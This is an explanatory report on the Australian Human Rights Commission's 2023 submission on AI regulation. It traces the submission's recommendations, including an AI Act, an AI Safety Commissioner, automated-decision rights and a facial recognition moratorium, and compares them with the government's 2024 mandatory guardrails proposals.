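# The Australian Human Rights Commission's 2023 submission on Safe and Responsible AI in Australia

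## The Commission, its 2021 report and the 2023 consultation

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a submission to the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the Department), which was then asking the public how Australia should govern AI. The Commission made 47 recommendations, including a law specific to AI and an independent AI Safety Commissioner. The government proposed binding duties for high-risk AI in 2024 but dropped them in 2025, and the Commission is still asking for an AI Commissioner.

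### The Commission

The Commission is Australia's national human rights institution, a public body responsible for promoting and protecting human rights and independent of the government it advises. Parliament created it by statute, and section 11 of the Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986 sets out its functions. It can hold inquiries, publish reports and recommend changes to the law. It cannot make law, and ministers do not have to accept its recommendations or, as the history of its AI work shows, reply to them.

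Australia has no federal human rights act, as the Australian Human Rights Commission noted in *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), so those recommendations have more to cover. The country has signed seven core human rights treaties, but a treaty does not give anyone a claim in an Australian court until Parliament passes a statute. Parliament has done that for discrimination, in separate Acts on race, sex, disability and age. Someone who believes that an automated decision has violated a different right, such as the right to social security, must find another statute that applies.

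In March 2023 the Commission proposed a Human Rights Act to close this gap. According to Biometric Update's *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias*, the Act would require courts to interpret other legislation in line with it where possible, and would allow the Commission to conciliate human rights complaints by bringing the two sides together to settle them.

### The 2021 report

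Many of the Commission's July 2023 proposals go back to the Human Rights and Technology Project, a three-year inquiry it ran under Edward Santow, then Human Rights Commissioner. The Commission published a white paper with the World Economic Forum in January 2019 and its own draft proposals that December, and took written comments on both. It also held roundtables, interviewed experts and ran a national survey. An expert group, whose members included the computer scientist Toby Walsh and the former Chief Scientist Alan Finkel, advised on the work. Four partners contributed expertise and some of the resources: the federal Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, a law firm, a legal publisher and a university.

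The resulting report, Farthing, Howell and colleagues' *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (2021, "the 2021 report"), contains 38 recommendations. Santow addressed it to the Attorney-General on 1 March 2021. Sadler's *HRC calls for an AI Safety Commissioner* covered its tabling in Parliament that May.

Part of the report deals with access to communications technology for people with disability. The rest is mostly about what the Commission called AI-informed decision making, meaning decisions in which AI is a material factor and which have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The phrase about significant effects comes from the European Union's data protection law. It limits the definition, which covers a bank's refusal of a loan but not a film recommendation.

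For decisions of this kind, the Commission wanted systems tested before use and monitored afterwards. It also wanted people to get reasons for a decision and a way to challenge it if they thought it was wrong or unlawful. Before using AI to make administrative decisions, government agencies would have to complete a human rights impact assessment, which is a structured check of which rights a system affects. In the Commission's press release, *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021), Santow particularly emphasised a moratorium on some high-risk uses of facial recognition and on opaque "black box" AI in decision making.

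### The proposed AI Safety Commissioner

To support all this, the Commission proposed a new public office, the AI Safety Commissioner. Farthing and colleagues use bank lending to explain why it is needed. Banks have always judged whether an applicant is creditworthy, and the law on lending still applies when software makes the judgement. But the regulator's staff now have to understand the software well enough to tell whether the bank is obeying the law. The federal privacy regulator told the inquiry that regulators needed this kind of technical expertise and that a central body could supply it.

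The Commission therefore made strengthening existing regulators the office's main job. In recommendation 22, it also proposed that the office monitor and investigate trends in the use of AI, especially where human rights are at particular risk, provide independent expertise to policy makers, and issue guidance to government and business on complying with legal and ethical requirements.

In Recommendation 23, the Commission said the office should be independent of government in its structure, operations and legal mandate, but could either stand alone or sit within an existing body. Australia had examples of both. The eSafety Commissioner, who deals with online harm, was a separate office with staff from the media regulator, while the National Children's Commissioner sits within the Commission.

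The Commission said the federal government should provide all or most of the office's funding. Responsible Technology Australia had suggested a levy on industry, and the Commission left room for outside income if safeguards kept out commercial pressure. One weakness of public funding is that the government would set the budget of an office that the Commission also thought suitable for auditing government agencies' use of AI.

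The Commissioner would also have to consider how AI affects vulnerable and marginalised people, and draw on diverse expertise, partly by convening an AI advisory council. For the council, the Commission suggested senior people from the competition, privacy and online safety regulators, the national science agency CSIRO and several other bodies. All the bodies it named were public, which is a little odd since many participants in the inquiry had hoped the new office would give civil society a say.

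People who commented on the idea disagreed about whether the office should promote innovation as well as rights. The Commission decided it should not, arguing that many companies already have a commercial reason to promote AI, while far fewer bodies look after safety and human rights.

The Commission also decided that the office should not regulate AI. AI is a cluster of technologies with almost limitless uses, only some of which affect human rights, so the Commission expected rules about particular uses to work better than rules about the technology. The Digital Industry Group, which represents companies including Google and Facebook, was wary of a new AI regulator for much the same reason. The NSW Bar Association, however, thought that perhaps the office should have enforcement powers, and the NSW Council for Civil Liberties wanted it to audit systems for bias and impose bans or fines.

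The Commission's compromise was a power to investigate or audit AI systems, including their algorithms, sparingly and only in some circumstances. This power appears in the discussion but not in recommendation 22, which covers only investigating "developments and trends". A government could therefore adopt the recommendation exactly as written and create an office with no right to inspect anyone's system.

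As far as the public record shows, the government never formally answered the 2021 report. The report had gone to a minister in the Morrison government, which lost office in May 2022. In March 2023 Biometric Update noted that there was still no response. By October 2024 the Australian Human Rights Commission was complaining that most of the 38 recommendations had not been implemented.

The Commission kept making the proposal anyway. In April 2023 it repeated recommendations 22 and 23 to the United Nations in *Human Rights in the Digital Age* (2023). More recently it has again listed an AI Commissioner among the measures it wants, though it said the government's AI Safety Institute may do part of that commissioner's job.

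### The 2023 consultation

On 1 June 2023, the Albanese government released a discussion paper, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", along with a scientific report on generative AI. In *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic, the minister responsible, acknowledged that Australia already had some safeguards and described the task as checking whether they were "fit for purpose".

The Department's consultation had 20 questions, which the law firm Cornwalls reproduced in *Mind the Gap* (2023). The Department asked which risks existing regulation missed, and what the government could do about them with or without new rules. It also asked whether public and private users of AI should face different requirements, where transparency mattered most, and whether any uses should be banned outright. None of the questions mentions human rights. But the Department counted even simple rules-based algorithms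 as AI and included automated decision-making that might involve no AI, which left the Commission room to discuss failures such as Robodebt, the government's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts.

Seven of the questions were about a risk-based approach, in which legal duties increase with the risk of a particular use. Software that sorts parcels would carry few or no duties, while software that could injure someone would carry many more. Mondaq's *Calculated risk* (2023) identified this approach as the paper's particular focus and noted that the European Union also favoured it. The approach spares businesses with harmless uses the cost of compliance, but it is difficult to settle what counts as high risk and who should decide.

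The Department's draft had three risk tiers, low, medium and high. According to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), the draft's concept of high risk centred on impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and its two examples were robots in surgery and self-driving cars. This test is better suited to physical danger than to unfairness. When a hiring system wrongly rejects one applicant, the harm is usually reversible and, taken alone, hardly systemic. The European Union's proposed AI law instead listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, law enforcement and biometric identification. Australia's choice between these methods mattered greatly to the Commission because its main concern was unfair decisions about individuals.

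Others also criticised the draft. Floreani (2023), writing for the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch in *Submission*, supported risk-based regulation but doubted that this version was sophisticated enough to work, and asked for a federal human rights charter to support it. The Gradient Institute, a research body that had worked with the Commission on algorithmic bias in 2020, objected that the draft did not target controls at the risks of each specific application. It also said the approach did not address the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

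The Department also asked whether the approach should be voluntary or compulsory, and whether it should apply to the developers of AI, the organisations that deploy it, or both. These questions mattered at least as much as the risk tiers. A well-defined high-risk category does little for people affected by a decision if companies can choose whether to comply with its requirements.

The consultation was due to close on 26 July 2023, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources took responses until 4 August. It received over 500 submissions, more than a fifth of them from individuals. Another 345 people attended virtual town halls and over 200 went to roundtables.

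### The laws that already applied to AI

Australia had no general AI statute in 2023, but many existing laws already applied to businesses and individuals who built or used AI. The Australian Government listed privacy, online safety, corporations, intellectual property and anti-discrimination law, which apply across the economy. Sector-specific rules for medical devices, motor vehicles, airline safety and financial services also affect some AI. The main dispute was whether these laws were enough, since better training does not let a regulator act where the law gives it no power.

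Privacy law covers the personal information that developers collect to train AI systems and that users type into them. Its limits were well known before the AI consultation. Farthing and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by the competition regulator that individual consumers could not sue directly over a breach of the Privacy Act 1988. The Commission wanted Parliament to let people sue for serious invasions of privacy, partly as a barrier to wide-scale surveillance.

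Consumer law prohibits misleading and deceptive conduct, whether or not a business uses AI to engage in it. Respondents to the consultation were less sure whether consumer law could make someone liable for generating a deepfake, a realistic but false image or recording of a real person. Online safety law deals with abusive material on the internet, which generative AI makes easier to produce. The government was preparing to review the Online Safety Act 2021.

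Anti-discrimination law is the Commission's main area of expertise. The Department's discussion paper gave examples of AI bias leading to discrimination by race, sex and other protected categories, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*. An employer that turns away women because its software ranks them lower may well be breaking the Sex Discrimination Act. But a rejected applicant has to prove it, and she may not know that software ranked her, let alone how. The Commission later warned that opaque systems could leave people with an "unattainable burden of proof" under the discrimination Acts and the Fair Work Act 2009, which covers unfair dismissal.

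Most of this law outside the specialised sectors has the same problem, which is that it takes effect after a person has suffered harm, found out the cause and complained. Respondents to the consultation named at least ten legal frameworks that might need updating or clarifying for AI. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Australia Needs AI Regulation* called the whole arrangement "patchwork at best".

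The Commission's submission, number 212 in the consultation, is dated 26 July 2023, the original deadline. (Its web page, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *The Need for Human Rights-centred AI* (2023), is dated 3 August.) The Commission responded to both the discussion paper, which it cited as "Supporting responsible AI", and the scientific report on generative AI. It addressed only some of the Department's 20 questions, starting with the one about risks that existing regulation did not cover.

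## What the Commission recommended in July 2023

The Australian Human Rights Commission devoted its first 20 recommendations to particular risks, such as invasions of privacy and disinformation. The other 27 are mostly about law and oversight, including what people should be able to find out when software helps make a decision about them.

| Recommendations | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Privacy |
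| 3–6 | Neurotechnology and the metaverse |
| 7–9 | Consumer chatbots |
| 10–11 | Environmental reporting; training on the limits of AI |
| 12–18 | Disinformation, digital literacy and deepfakes |
| 19–20 | Dismissal by AI; people with disability |
| 21–23 | Review of existing laws and an AI Act |
| 24–26 | AI Safety Commissioner and existing regulators |
| 27–32 | Automated decisions by government |
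| 33–38 | Automated decisions by business |
| 39–42 | Facial recognition |
| 43–47 | Human rights impact assessments, procurement and guidance |

### An AI Act for the gaps

The Commission wanted governments both to extend their existing laws to cover AI and to write a new law specific to it. Recommendation 21 was for federal, state and territory governments to review how well their legislation applied to AI. The Commission had in mind something like the federal review of the Privacy Act 1988, but faster. Recommendation 22 was for a new Act to deal with risks that existing law did not sufficiently address. The Commission thought some of these risks would probably remain even after governments had modernised their laws, because there can be harms that no statute covers.

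The Australian Human Rights Commission was more cautious on its website, where it wrote that Parliament should introduce an AI Act only for gaps that existing legislation could not fill. On that reading of the recommendation, a government could carry out every review conscientiously and conclude that it needed no Act.

Businesses were worried about duplicated rules. An employer that uses hiring software already has to follow discrimination and privacy law, and gains nothing from a third set of duties covering the same conduct. In response, the Commission proposed in Recommendation 23 that the Act should not duplicate existing regulation or add unnecessary complexity, and that the government body overseeing the Act should also oversee the reviews. The Commission did not name that body or explain how a federal body could oversee a state's review of its own statutes.

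It also left the contents of the Act largely open. Several later recommendations call for legislation without specifying whether it belongs in the AI Act. The submission has no section on the Department's three risk tiers, and the Commission mostly relied on its own test of whether a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The two approaches give quite different results for software that assesses loan or job applicants. The Department's draft rated such software only medium risk, according to the summary in *An AI balancing act* (Mellis and Thomas, 2023), but these are the sort of decisions the Commission most wanted to regulate.

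An AI Act also fits poorly with the 2021 report, in which the Australian Human Rights Commission generally opposed regulating AI as a technology. One reason was that "AI" has no precise meaning, so a law about AI might not be clear enough for people to follow or for courts to enforce. The Commission preferred to regulate outcomes, for example by requiring that a decision be procedurally fair however it is made. Confining the Act to gaps would reduce this problem, but Parliament would still have to define AI.

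Two weeks later, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney developed the idea further in its own submission, *Department of Industry, Science and Resources Discussion Paper, ‘Safe and responsible AI’* (Davis, Farthing and Santow, 2023), which proposed a framework Act. The Act would define key terms, such as what counts as "reasons" for an AI-informed decision, and let the industry minister make more detailed rules. The Commission had cited the European Union's draft AI Act as an example of AI-specific legislation. Davis and colleagues wanted equivalent protection for Australians but advised against copying the European text or structure, because they did not think a single comprehensive statute suited Australia.

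The Commission also recommended a narrower search for gaps in the law, starting where there was public concern and a serious risk of harm. This would be quicker than asking every Australian government to review its laws, but it could easily miss problems that nobody had complained about yet.

### The AI Safety Commissioner

In recommendation 24, the Australian Human Rights Commission repeated its 2021 proposal for an AI Safety Commissioner, who would build regulators' skills, watch trends in AI, advise policy makers and issue guidance. In recommendation 26, the Commission added that the office's guidance should draw on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. Because the office would take time to create, the Commission also recommended that governments strengthen existing regulators in the meantime, including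 with more money (recommendation 25).

The Commission made these proposals in reply to a question about "non-regulatory initiatives". That label describes the office's powers fairly well, because the AI Safety Commissioner could not fine a company or order it to withdraw a product. But it is not a perfect fit, because Parliament would have to legislate to create an independent statutory office. Mellis and Thomas also described the Department's non-regulatory options as excluding even guidance designed to influence companies, which is one of the office's four functions.

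This leaves open who would enforce the AI Act. To enforce it, the AI Safety Commissioner would need powers that recommendation 24 does not include. Otherwise, Australia would need a second new body or an existing regulator willing to do it.

Davis and colleagues proposed that their AI Act establish an "AI Commissioner" with an "almost identical function". Their commissioner would also draw together policy from federal, state and territory departments. They acknowledged that two of the three authors had been responsible for the Commission's original recommendation, so their support is weak evidence that other experts shared the idea.

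The Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the automated welfare debt scheme, gave more independent support to part of the proposal for an AI Safety Commissioner. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the inquiry recommended a body to monitor automated decision-making by government agencies. That body would have a much narrower role than the Commissioner, who would also advise business.

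### Automated decisions by government

Recommendations 27 to 32 come from the 2021 report with few changes. Recommendation 32 is slightly weaker than the 2021 version because it covers only current government uses of AI in decisions, while in 2021 the Commission wanted an audit of all current or proposed uses.

Robodebt shows how these rules would work. As the Australian Human Rights Commission described the scheme, software compared the income people declared to the tax office with the income they reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. It treated any discrepancy as undeclared income and automatically generated a debt notice. Many debts were wrong because the calculation spread annual income evenly across the year, so someone who worked only a few months could appear to have earned money while on benefits. Kathleen Madgwick told the Royal Commission that her son Jarrad took his own life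 hours after learning of a $2,000 debt.

If a casual worker received one of these notices, recommendation 31 would require the agency to tell her that AI had played a material part in the decision and how she could challenge it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had urged the department to make its letters clearer and give people better information.

Next, she could ask for reasons. Where a statute requires written reasons, section 25D of the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 obliges the decision maker to set out its findings on the important facts and refer to the evidence. Recommendation 28 would make clear that this applies to automated decisions. The worker would learn what income the agency thought she had earned and where it got the figure. The recommendation would not create a right to reasons if no law already gave her one.

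Recommendation 28 would also entitle her to a technical explanation that an expert could check. Hers would show the averaging, and she might spot the mistake herself. With more complicated software she would need help. The Commission noted in 2021 that a Federal Court judge had relied on four computer scientists to establish how an online vendor's algorithm made recommendations to consumers. It mentioned a suggestion that government could provide neutral experts, but did not include this in the recommendation.

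In Recommendation 30, the Commission proposed merits review, in which an independent tribunal reconsiders the decision itself, including the facts, and can replace it. The worker could show the tribunal her payslips. People could already appeal Centrelink debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, so she would mainly gain a notice telling her that she could appeal. Merits review would add more in areas of government where no such appeal existed.

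Recommendation 27 would stop government from making automated decisions for which it could not generate reasons or a technical explanation. It probably would not have stopped Robodebt, which the Commission cited as an example of the danger of systems that cannot produce clear reasons. Averaging a person's income is simple arithmetic, and the agency could have explained it. The problem was that the method was wrong and the scheme was illegal. A ban on unexplainable decisions is better suited to machine learning systems whose developers cannot explain a particular result.

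The remaining two recommendations would have helped her only indirectly. Under Recommendation 29, an expert body would write guidance on how to give reasons. The audit in Recommendation 32 might have found the faulty calculation before she complained.

The recommendations are also drafted inconsistently. Recommendations 27 and 28 mention automation as well as AI, while 30 and 31 mention only AI. The Commission adopted the Department's separate definitions of the two, so a scheme like Robodebt, which ran on simple arithmetic, might not count as AI. In that case, the new rules on notice and appeals would not cover the worker.

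### Automated decisions by business

The worker would have fewer rights if a private lender sent her a similar demand. Recommendation 36 would require the lender to tell her that it had materially used AI, but not to tell her how to challenge the result.

Recommendation 37 would help her if the dispute reached court. The law would presume that the lender was legally liable for its decision, whether or not software had made it, unless the lender showed otherwise. Under recommendation 38, a court or regulator with the power to demand information could still do so when the lender's technology made it hard to comply. If the lender failed to comply for that reason, the court could draw an adverse inference, meaning it could assume something unfavourable about how the lender had made the decision. A company would therefore gain less from using software that nobody could examine.

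None of the 47 recommendations is as strong as a measure the Commission considered in 2019. It asked then whether the law should presume an AI-informed decision unlawful if the person responsible could not reasonably explain it. According to the Commission, Amazon Web Services thought this disproportionate and likely to inhibit innovation.

The recommendations also don't include a general right to reasons from private companies. The Australian Human Rights Commission called a right to request reasons "more pressing than ever" but said that explanation functions still needed significant work. Recommendations 33 to 35 deal with that work. Designers of AI products that have legal or similarly significant effects would have to build in a way to explain the results, and buyers would get clear instructions for using it. The lender would then be able to explain its decision to the worker, but none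 of the three recommendations would require it to.

The Commission accepted that small and medium-sized businesses might struggle with the cost and time of extracting an explanation from a complex system, but said the expense "must be overcome". It proposed no exemption based on size, though it hoped that research and government guidance would help. Making designers responsible also helps a small estate agency that buys software to screen tenants, but not a small start-up that writes it.

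Notices also cost money, and during the 2021 inquiry the Digital Industry Group warned that uninformative ones could cause "notice fatigue". But in a 2020 poll for the Commission, 85 per cent of people said it was very or somewhat important to know when a computer program had made a decision about them. HRM's *Australia needs better AI regulation, says Human Rights Commission* cites a government survey from the same year in which 84 per cent thought people should have a right to know. These polls are good evidence that people want to be told, but not much evidence that they would keep reading notices after receiving many of them.

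### Facial recognition

The Commission agreed that laws aimed at a single technology are generally undesirable, but made an exception for facial recognition. It pointed out that governments already have strict laws for high-risk fields such as aviation and gene technology. Davis and colleagues also preferred technology-neutral law and made the same exception.

The Australian Human Rights Commission gave evidence of both benefits and harms from facial recognition. In 2018, police in Delhi used it to reunite nearly 3,000 children with their parents in four days. In 2020, critics objected when the Indian government used it to help arrest people protesting against a citizenship law. The company Clearview AI had collected about three billion images of faces from public websites and licensed its database to more than 600 law enforcement agencies. Police had also arrested people after false matches,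 and critics often found the technology less accurate for women and people from minority racial groups.

Better software could reduce those errors, but it would not address the Commission's other two concerns, surveillance and profiling. A more accurate system might make both easier.

Recommendation 39 is for an audit of how government agencies use the technology. Under recommendation 40, federal, state and territory governments would pass laws specifically regulating facial recognition and other biometric technology, meaning technology that identifies or analyses people by their physical characteristics. Until those laws took effect, recommendation 42 would impose a moratorium on using such technology:

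- to make decisions with legal or similarly significant consequences for a person; or
- in any other setting that poses a high risk to human rights, with police work and other law enforcement given as examples.

The proposed moratorium would still have let people unlock their phones with their faces. It had no fixed end date and would have lasted until governments legislated. It made no exception for beneficial uses, so it could well have stopped police from using facial recognition to search for missing children, as police in Delhi had done. The Commission acknowledged that regulating a technology can delay its adoption and economic benefits, but considered unregulated facial recognition an unacceptable risk.

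In the text below the recommendation, the Commission described the moratorium more narrowly, as applying only to decisions that affect legal or similarly significant rights. Under the recommendation, a shop that scans every customer's face and stores the data might have to stop, if scanning counted as a high risk to human rights. Under the narrower description it could probably continue, as long as it made no important decisions about most of those customers. The issue was current in 2023, when the privacy regulator was investigating the retailers Kmart and Bunnings over their use of facial recognition.

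For the permanent law, the Commission recommended that governments consult on implementing a Model Law that the Human Technology Institute had published in 2022 (recommendation 41). As Davis and colleagues summarised it, the Model Law would require an impact assessment for each use of facial recognition and prohibit those assessed as high-risk. A regulator could make an exception for a use that human rights law justified, such as a tool that helps blind people "read" the emotions of those around them. There were also exceptions for academic research and for specific law enforcement and national security purposes. The Model Law might therefore have allowed police some of the uses that they lost under the moratorium.

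### Human rights impact assessments

Recommendation 43 repeats the 2021 proposal for compulsory human rights impact assessments before government agencies use AI in administrative decisions. The agency would consult the public, especially the people most likely to be affected. The assessment would cover whether the system complied with Australia's human rights obligations, whether it automated decisions that call for discretion, whether people could properly review its decisions, and whether legislation authorised and governed it.

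For Robodebt, the check on legal authority might have helped more than all the rules on notices and reasons, because an honest check could have stopped the scheme before any letters were sent. During the 2021 inquiry, a few participants objected that public consultation would cost too much and take too long. That concern is fair for minor systems, and recommendation 43 does not exempt them.

In its discussion of public trust, the Australian Human Rights Commission suggested that government also require assessments from organisations that develop and train AI. Recommendation 43 covers only government departments and agencies. Recommendation 45 would reach some developers indirectly, by changing procurement rules so that suppliers had to protect human rights when designing the decision-making tools they sold to the federal government. It would not apply to a company that sold only to banks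 or employers.

Davis and colleagues proposed an assurance framework for industry to fill this gap, a set of checks that would combine legal requirements with good practice. They based it on one in New South Wales, where state agencies assess their own AI projects and an outside committee examines those worth more than $5 million. A minister could update such a framework faster than Parliament could amend an Act.

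The Commission also changed its mind about who should design an assessment tool for business. In 2021 it had given this job to the future AI Safety Commissioner. By 2023 it thought the work was too urgent to wait, but it did not give the job to anyone else in its 47 recommendations.

The last few recommendations call for a taskforce to promote attention to human rights in the design of AI and advise on technical standards (44), and for an expert body to give businesses guidance on human oversight (46). The Commission also asked for resources so that it could write guidelines on AI and discrimination law (47).

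### Privacy, disinformation and other risks

The Commission argued that consent is a weak protection for privacy. People often keep using services that they know threaten their privacy, partly because there is no good alternative and the company's terms are take-it-or-leave-it. Recommendation 1 is therefore to consider models that do not leave individuals mainly responsible for protecting their own data. One possibility the Commission mentioned was a duty on businesses to act in their customers' best interests when using their data. Recommendation 2 is to adopt the proposed Privacy Act reforms for AI and automated decisions.

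The Commission wanted specific regulation and prolonged testing of consumer chatbots. Researchers posing as a 13-year-old had obtained seriously inappropriate advice from Snapchat's My AI.

The Commission proposed a permanent government taskforce on disinformation and a duty on social media companies to report suspected cases to it. It recognised the danger to free expression, warned against letting any one body become the "sole arbiter" of truth, and wanted strong safeguards and public reporting on the taskforce's work. But the proposal is broader than the Commission's argument for it. The discussion describes companies reporting suspected interference, such as coordinated networks of fake accounts, whereas under recommendation 13 they would report suspected misinformation. The Commission defined misinformation to include false statements that people make by honest mistake, so the duty could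 cover a very large number of ordinary posts.

The Commission's proposals on deepfakes were milder: research into detecting them, education, and a review of whether existing law could deal with harmful ones. Recommendation 19 is that businesses should not use AI to help dismiss employees unless the AI can provide genuine reasons of the kind unfair dismissal law requires. In Recommendation 20, the Commission asks the Department to consider 15 recommendations from the 2021 report on people with disability, so the full list contains more than 47 recommendations.

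Four recommendations concern neurotechnology, which records or alters brain activity, and the metaverse, a network of immersive virtual worlds. The Commission described an experiment in which AI turned brain scans into a rough paraphrase of what a person was hearing. It asked for a review of the law on neurotechnology and an independent report on the metaverse.

The Commission's discussion of risks has ten parts, none of which is about catastrophic harm from frontier models or humans losing control of them. It discussed large language models, but in connection with problems such as privacy, disinformation and electricity use. It perhaps came closest to either topic when it warned that deepfakes could distort decisions during a military crisis.

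Others did raise these dangers with the government. In *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, the campaign group Australians For AI Safety accused Husic of dismissing possible catastrophic harms as "darkly negative". Gradient Institute's *Submission response to AI regulation discussion paper* (2023) proposes a government body that would help existing regulators, much as the AI Safety Commissioner would, but could also write and perhaps enforce rules for developing frontier models. The Commission's proposed office could have monitored such models as part of its work on trends in AI, but would have had no power to restrain their developers.

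## From the interim response to the end of the mandatory guardrails, 2024–2025

On 17 January 2024, the Australian Government published its interim response to the 2023 consultation. It first wrote that existing laws "likely do not" adequately prevent AI from causing harm, then later in the document accepted that they do not. It also wanted more work on how the law responds after someone has suffered harm.

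The government committed to much less than this diagnosis might suggest. It promised to consider mandatory guardrails, meaning binding duties for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings, and to consult on whether to create them by amending existing laws or passing a new one. In one passage it was still deciding whether to have guardrails at all, though in another it was deciding only what they should be.

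The government started three smaller projects immediately. The National AI Centre would write a voluntary AI Safety Standard with industry. The Department would discuss voluntary labelling and watermarking of AI-generated material with companies, and set up a temporary expert group to advise on the guardrails.

Of the Commission's three best-known requests, only the AI Act remained possible. The government made no commitment to an AI Safety Commissioner. Many respondents had asked for a permanent expert advisory body, which could have done part of the Commissioner's job, but the government said only that it might consider one later. Its list of actions included neither the ban on real-time, wide-scale facial recognition that some respondents had wanted nor the moratorium that the Commission had requested.

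Respondents disagreed about how to legislate. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, through amendments or guidance from regulators, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or an AI Act. The Commission had asked for both approaches. Respondents did broadly agree that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. Husic said in iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI* that he had heard "loud and clear" that Australians wanted stronger guardrails for higher-risk AI.

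### How the Department defined high risk

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the guardrails in September 2024 in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a proposals paper for public comment. The Department now called the existing regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. It replaced the three tiers of its 2023 draft with a single category, high-risk AI, to which all ten guardrails would apply.

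An organisation would decide whether its use of AI was high-risk by considering possible harm to:

- a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations;
- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something similarly significant;
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups; and
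- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law.

It would also have to judge how severe and widespread the harm could be.

Human rights came first on the list, but this gave them no priority, because the Department wanted organisations to consider the principles as a whole. The reference to international obligations mattered more, because it extended the test beyond discrimination. An organisation could still argue that interfering with a right was justified, for example because it was necessary for public safety.

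This test suited the Commission's concerns much better than the 2023 draft, which had rated recruitment software as medium risk. The Department now gave the example of software that scans CVs and determines whether applicants are suitable for a job, which it called high-risk because it could discriminate and keep people out of work. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be high-risk.

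It is hard to tell how much of this improvement was due to the Commission. The Department cited the Commission's 2023 submission three times on bias and unequal outcomes, and the principle about "similarly significant" effects matches the test the Commission had used since 2021. But the Department traced that test to European data protection law and said its principles resembled those in the European Union and Canada, so it might well have arrived at them without the Commission.

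The principles also left the first judgement of whether a system was high-risk to the organisation that would have to meet the extra requirements if it was. The Department asked whether it should publish a list of high-risk uses instead, as the European Union and Canada had. A list is easier to apply, but it can include harmless software and may miss new uses.

Whether facial recognition counted as high-risk would depend on how an organisation used the results. Using it to unlock a personal phone was not necessarily high-risk. A shop that scanned its customers' faces might have to follow the guardrails, but it could keep scanning. Under the Commission's proposed moratorium, it might have had to stop. The Department left any new duties specific to biometric information to the reform of the Privacy Act. It also asked whether the government should ban some uses of AI.

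The Department treated general-purpose models separately because nobody can foresee all their uses. It proposed applying the guardrails to them all, and asked whether to define the high-risk ones by the principles or by technical capability, such as the amount of computation involved.

### The ten guardrails

The duties would fall on developers, who design, build, train or adapt AI, and on deployers, who use or supply it to provide a product or service. The last column of the table gives the Commission's nearest 2023 recommendations. The matches are fairly loose because the Department drew mainly on the European Union's AI Act, Canada's draft law and advice from experts and others it had consulted.

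| Guardrail | What organisations would have to do | Nearest 2023 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish their compliance process, including who is responsible for what and how they train staff | None |
| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks before use, then watch for new ones | 43 |
| 3. Data and security | Use lawful, suitable data, disclose its sources and protect the system | 1–2 |
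| 4. Testing | Test performance before release and monitor it afterwards | 7–9, for chatbots |
| 5. Human oversight | Make sure qualified people can understand the system and intervene or reverse its decisions | 46 |
| 6. Notice | Tell people about AI-enabled decisions and interactions, and try to make AI-generated content detectable | 31, 36 |
| 7. Challenge | Set up a complaints process and give people enough information to use it | 30–31 |
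| 8. Supply chain | Share information about the system; deployers also report serious failures to developers | 33–35 |
| 9. Records | Keep technical records and give them to authorities on request | 38 |
| 10. Conformity | Assess compliance before release and periodically afterwards | None |

The Commission had recommended stronger rights against government agencies than against companies, but the guardrails would treat the two alike. If a bank's AI system rejected a loan application, Recommendation 36 would require the bank only to tell the applicant that it had used AI. Guardrail 7 would also require the bank to give the applicant a way to contest the decision and enough information to do so effectively.

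She would complain to the bank, however, not to an independent tribunal. The guardrails would also give someone challenging a government decision less than the Commission's recommendations would, which included merits review and a technical explanation. But the Department expected the guardrails to work alongside existing rights under consumer and administrative law.

The guardrails would probably not have covered a scheme like Robodebt. The Department defined an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to produce an output, and averaging a person's income, as Robodebt did, does not obviously fit that definition. The Attorney-General's Department was responding to the Robodebt Royal Commission with a separate legal framework for automated decisions by government, which was still being developed.

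Guardrail 2 resembles the Commission's human rights impact assessment but has a broader purpose and is less detailed. Organisations would assess risks using the same principles that defined high-risk AI, so they would consider human rights indirectly. Unlike agencies under recommendation 43, they would not have to check whether legislation authorised the system. But guardrail 2 would also apply to companies.

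Guardrail 10 depends heavily on who assesses the AI systems. The Department suggested that this could be the developers themselves, a third party or a regulator, depending partly on whether Australia had enough qualified assessors. During the 2023 consultation, people had warned the government that companies assessing themselves would underestimate the risks.

Two of the duties for general-purpose models had no equivalent among the Commission's 47 recommendations. One would have required developers to conduct adversarial testing, deliberately probing a model for dangerous capabilities. The other would have required anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities to disclose the training run to the government. Since most such models come from overseas, the government would have needed a way to enforce these duties against foreign companies.

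The Department acknowledged that keeping records could be a major burden for small and medium-sized businesses, and suggested letting them complete less detailed documentation, as the European Union does.

### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The Department offered three legislative options. Consider a developer that sells one AI model to banks, hospitals and employers.

Under the first option, government would add the guardrails to existing laws, field by field. The developer's customers would deal with familiar regulators, and a business working in a single sector would face less duplication. But the bank and the hospital might end up with different rules for the same model, and some regulators might not act because they had other priorities or lacked money or technical skill. Regulators could impose duties before a product's release only where their existing laws allowed it, as the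 law on therapeutic goods does.

The second option was a framework Act containing one definition of high risk and one set of guardrails. The guardrails would not bind anyone until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them, and existing regulators would then enforce them with their existing penalties. The bank and the hospital would work from the same definitions. The developer might still not be covered, because many existing laws apply to businesses that use AI but not to those that build it.

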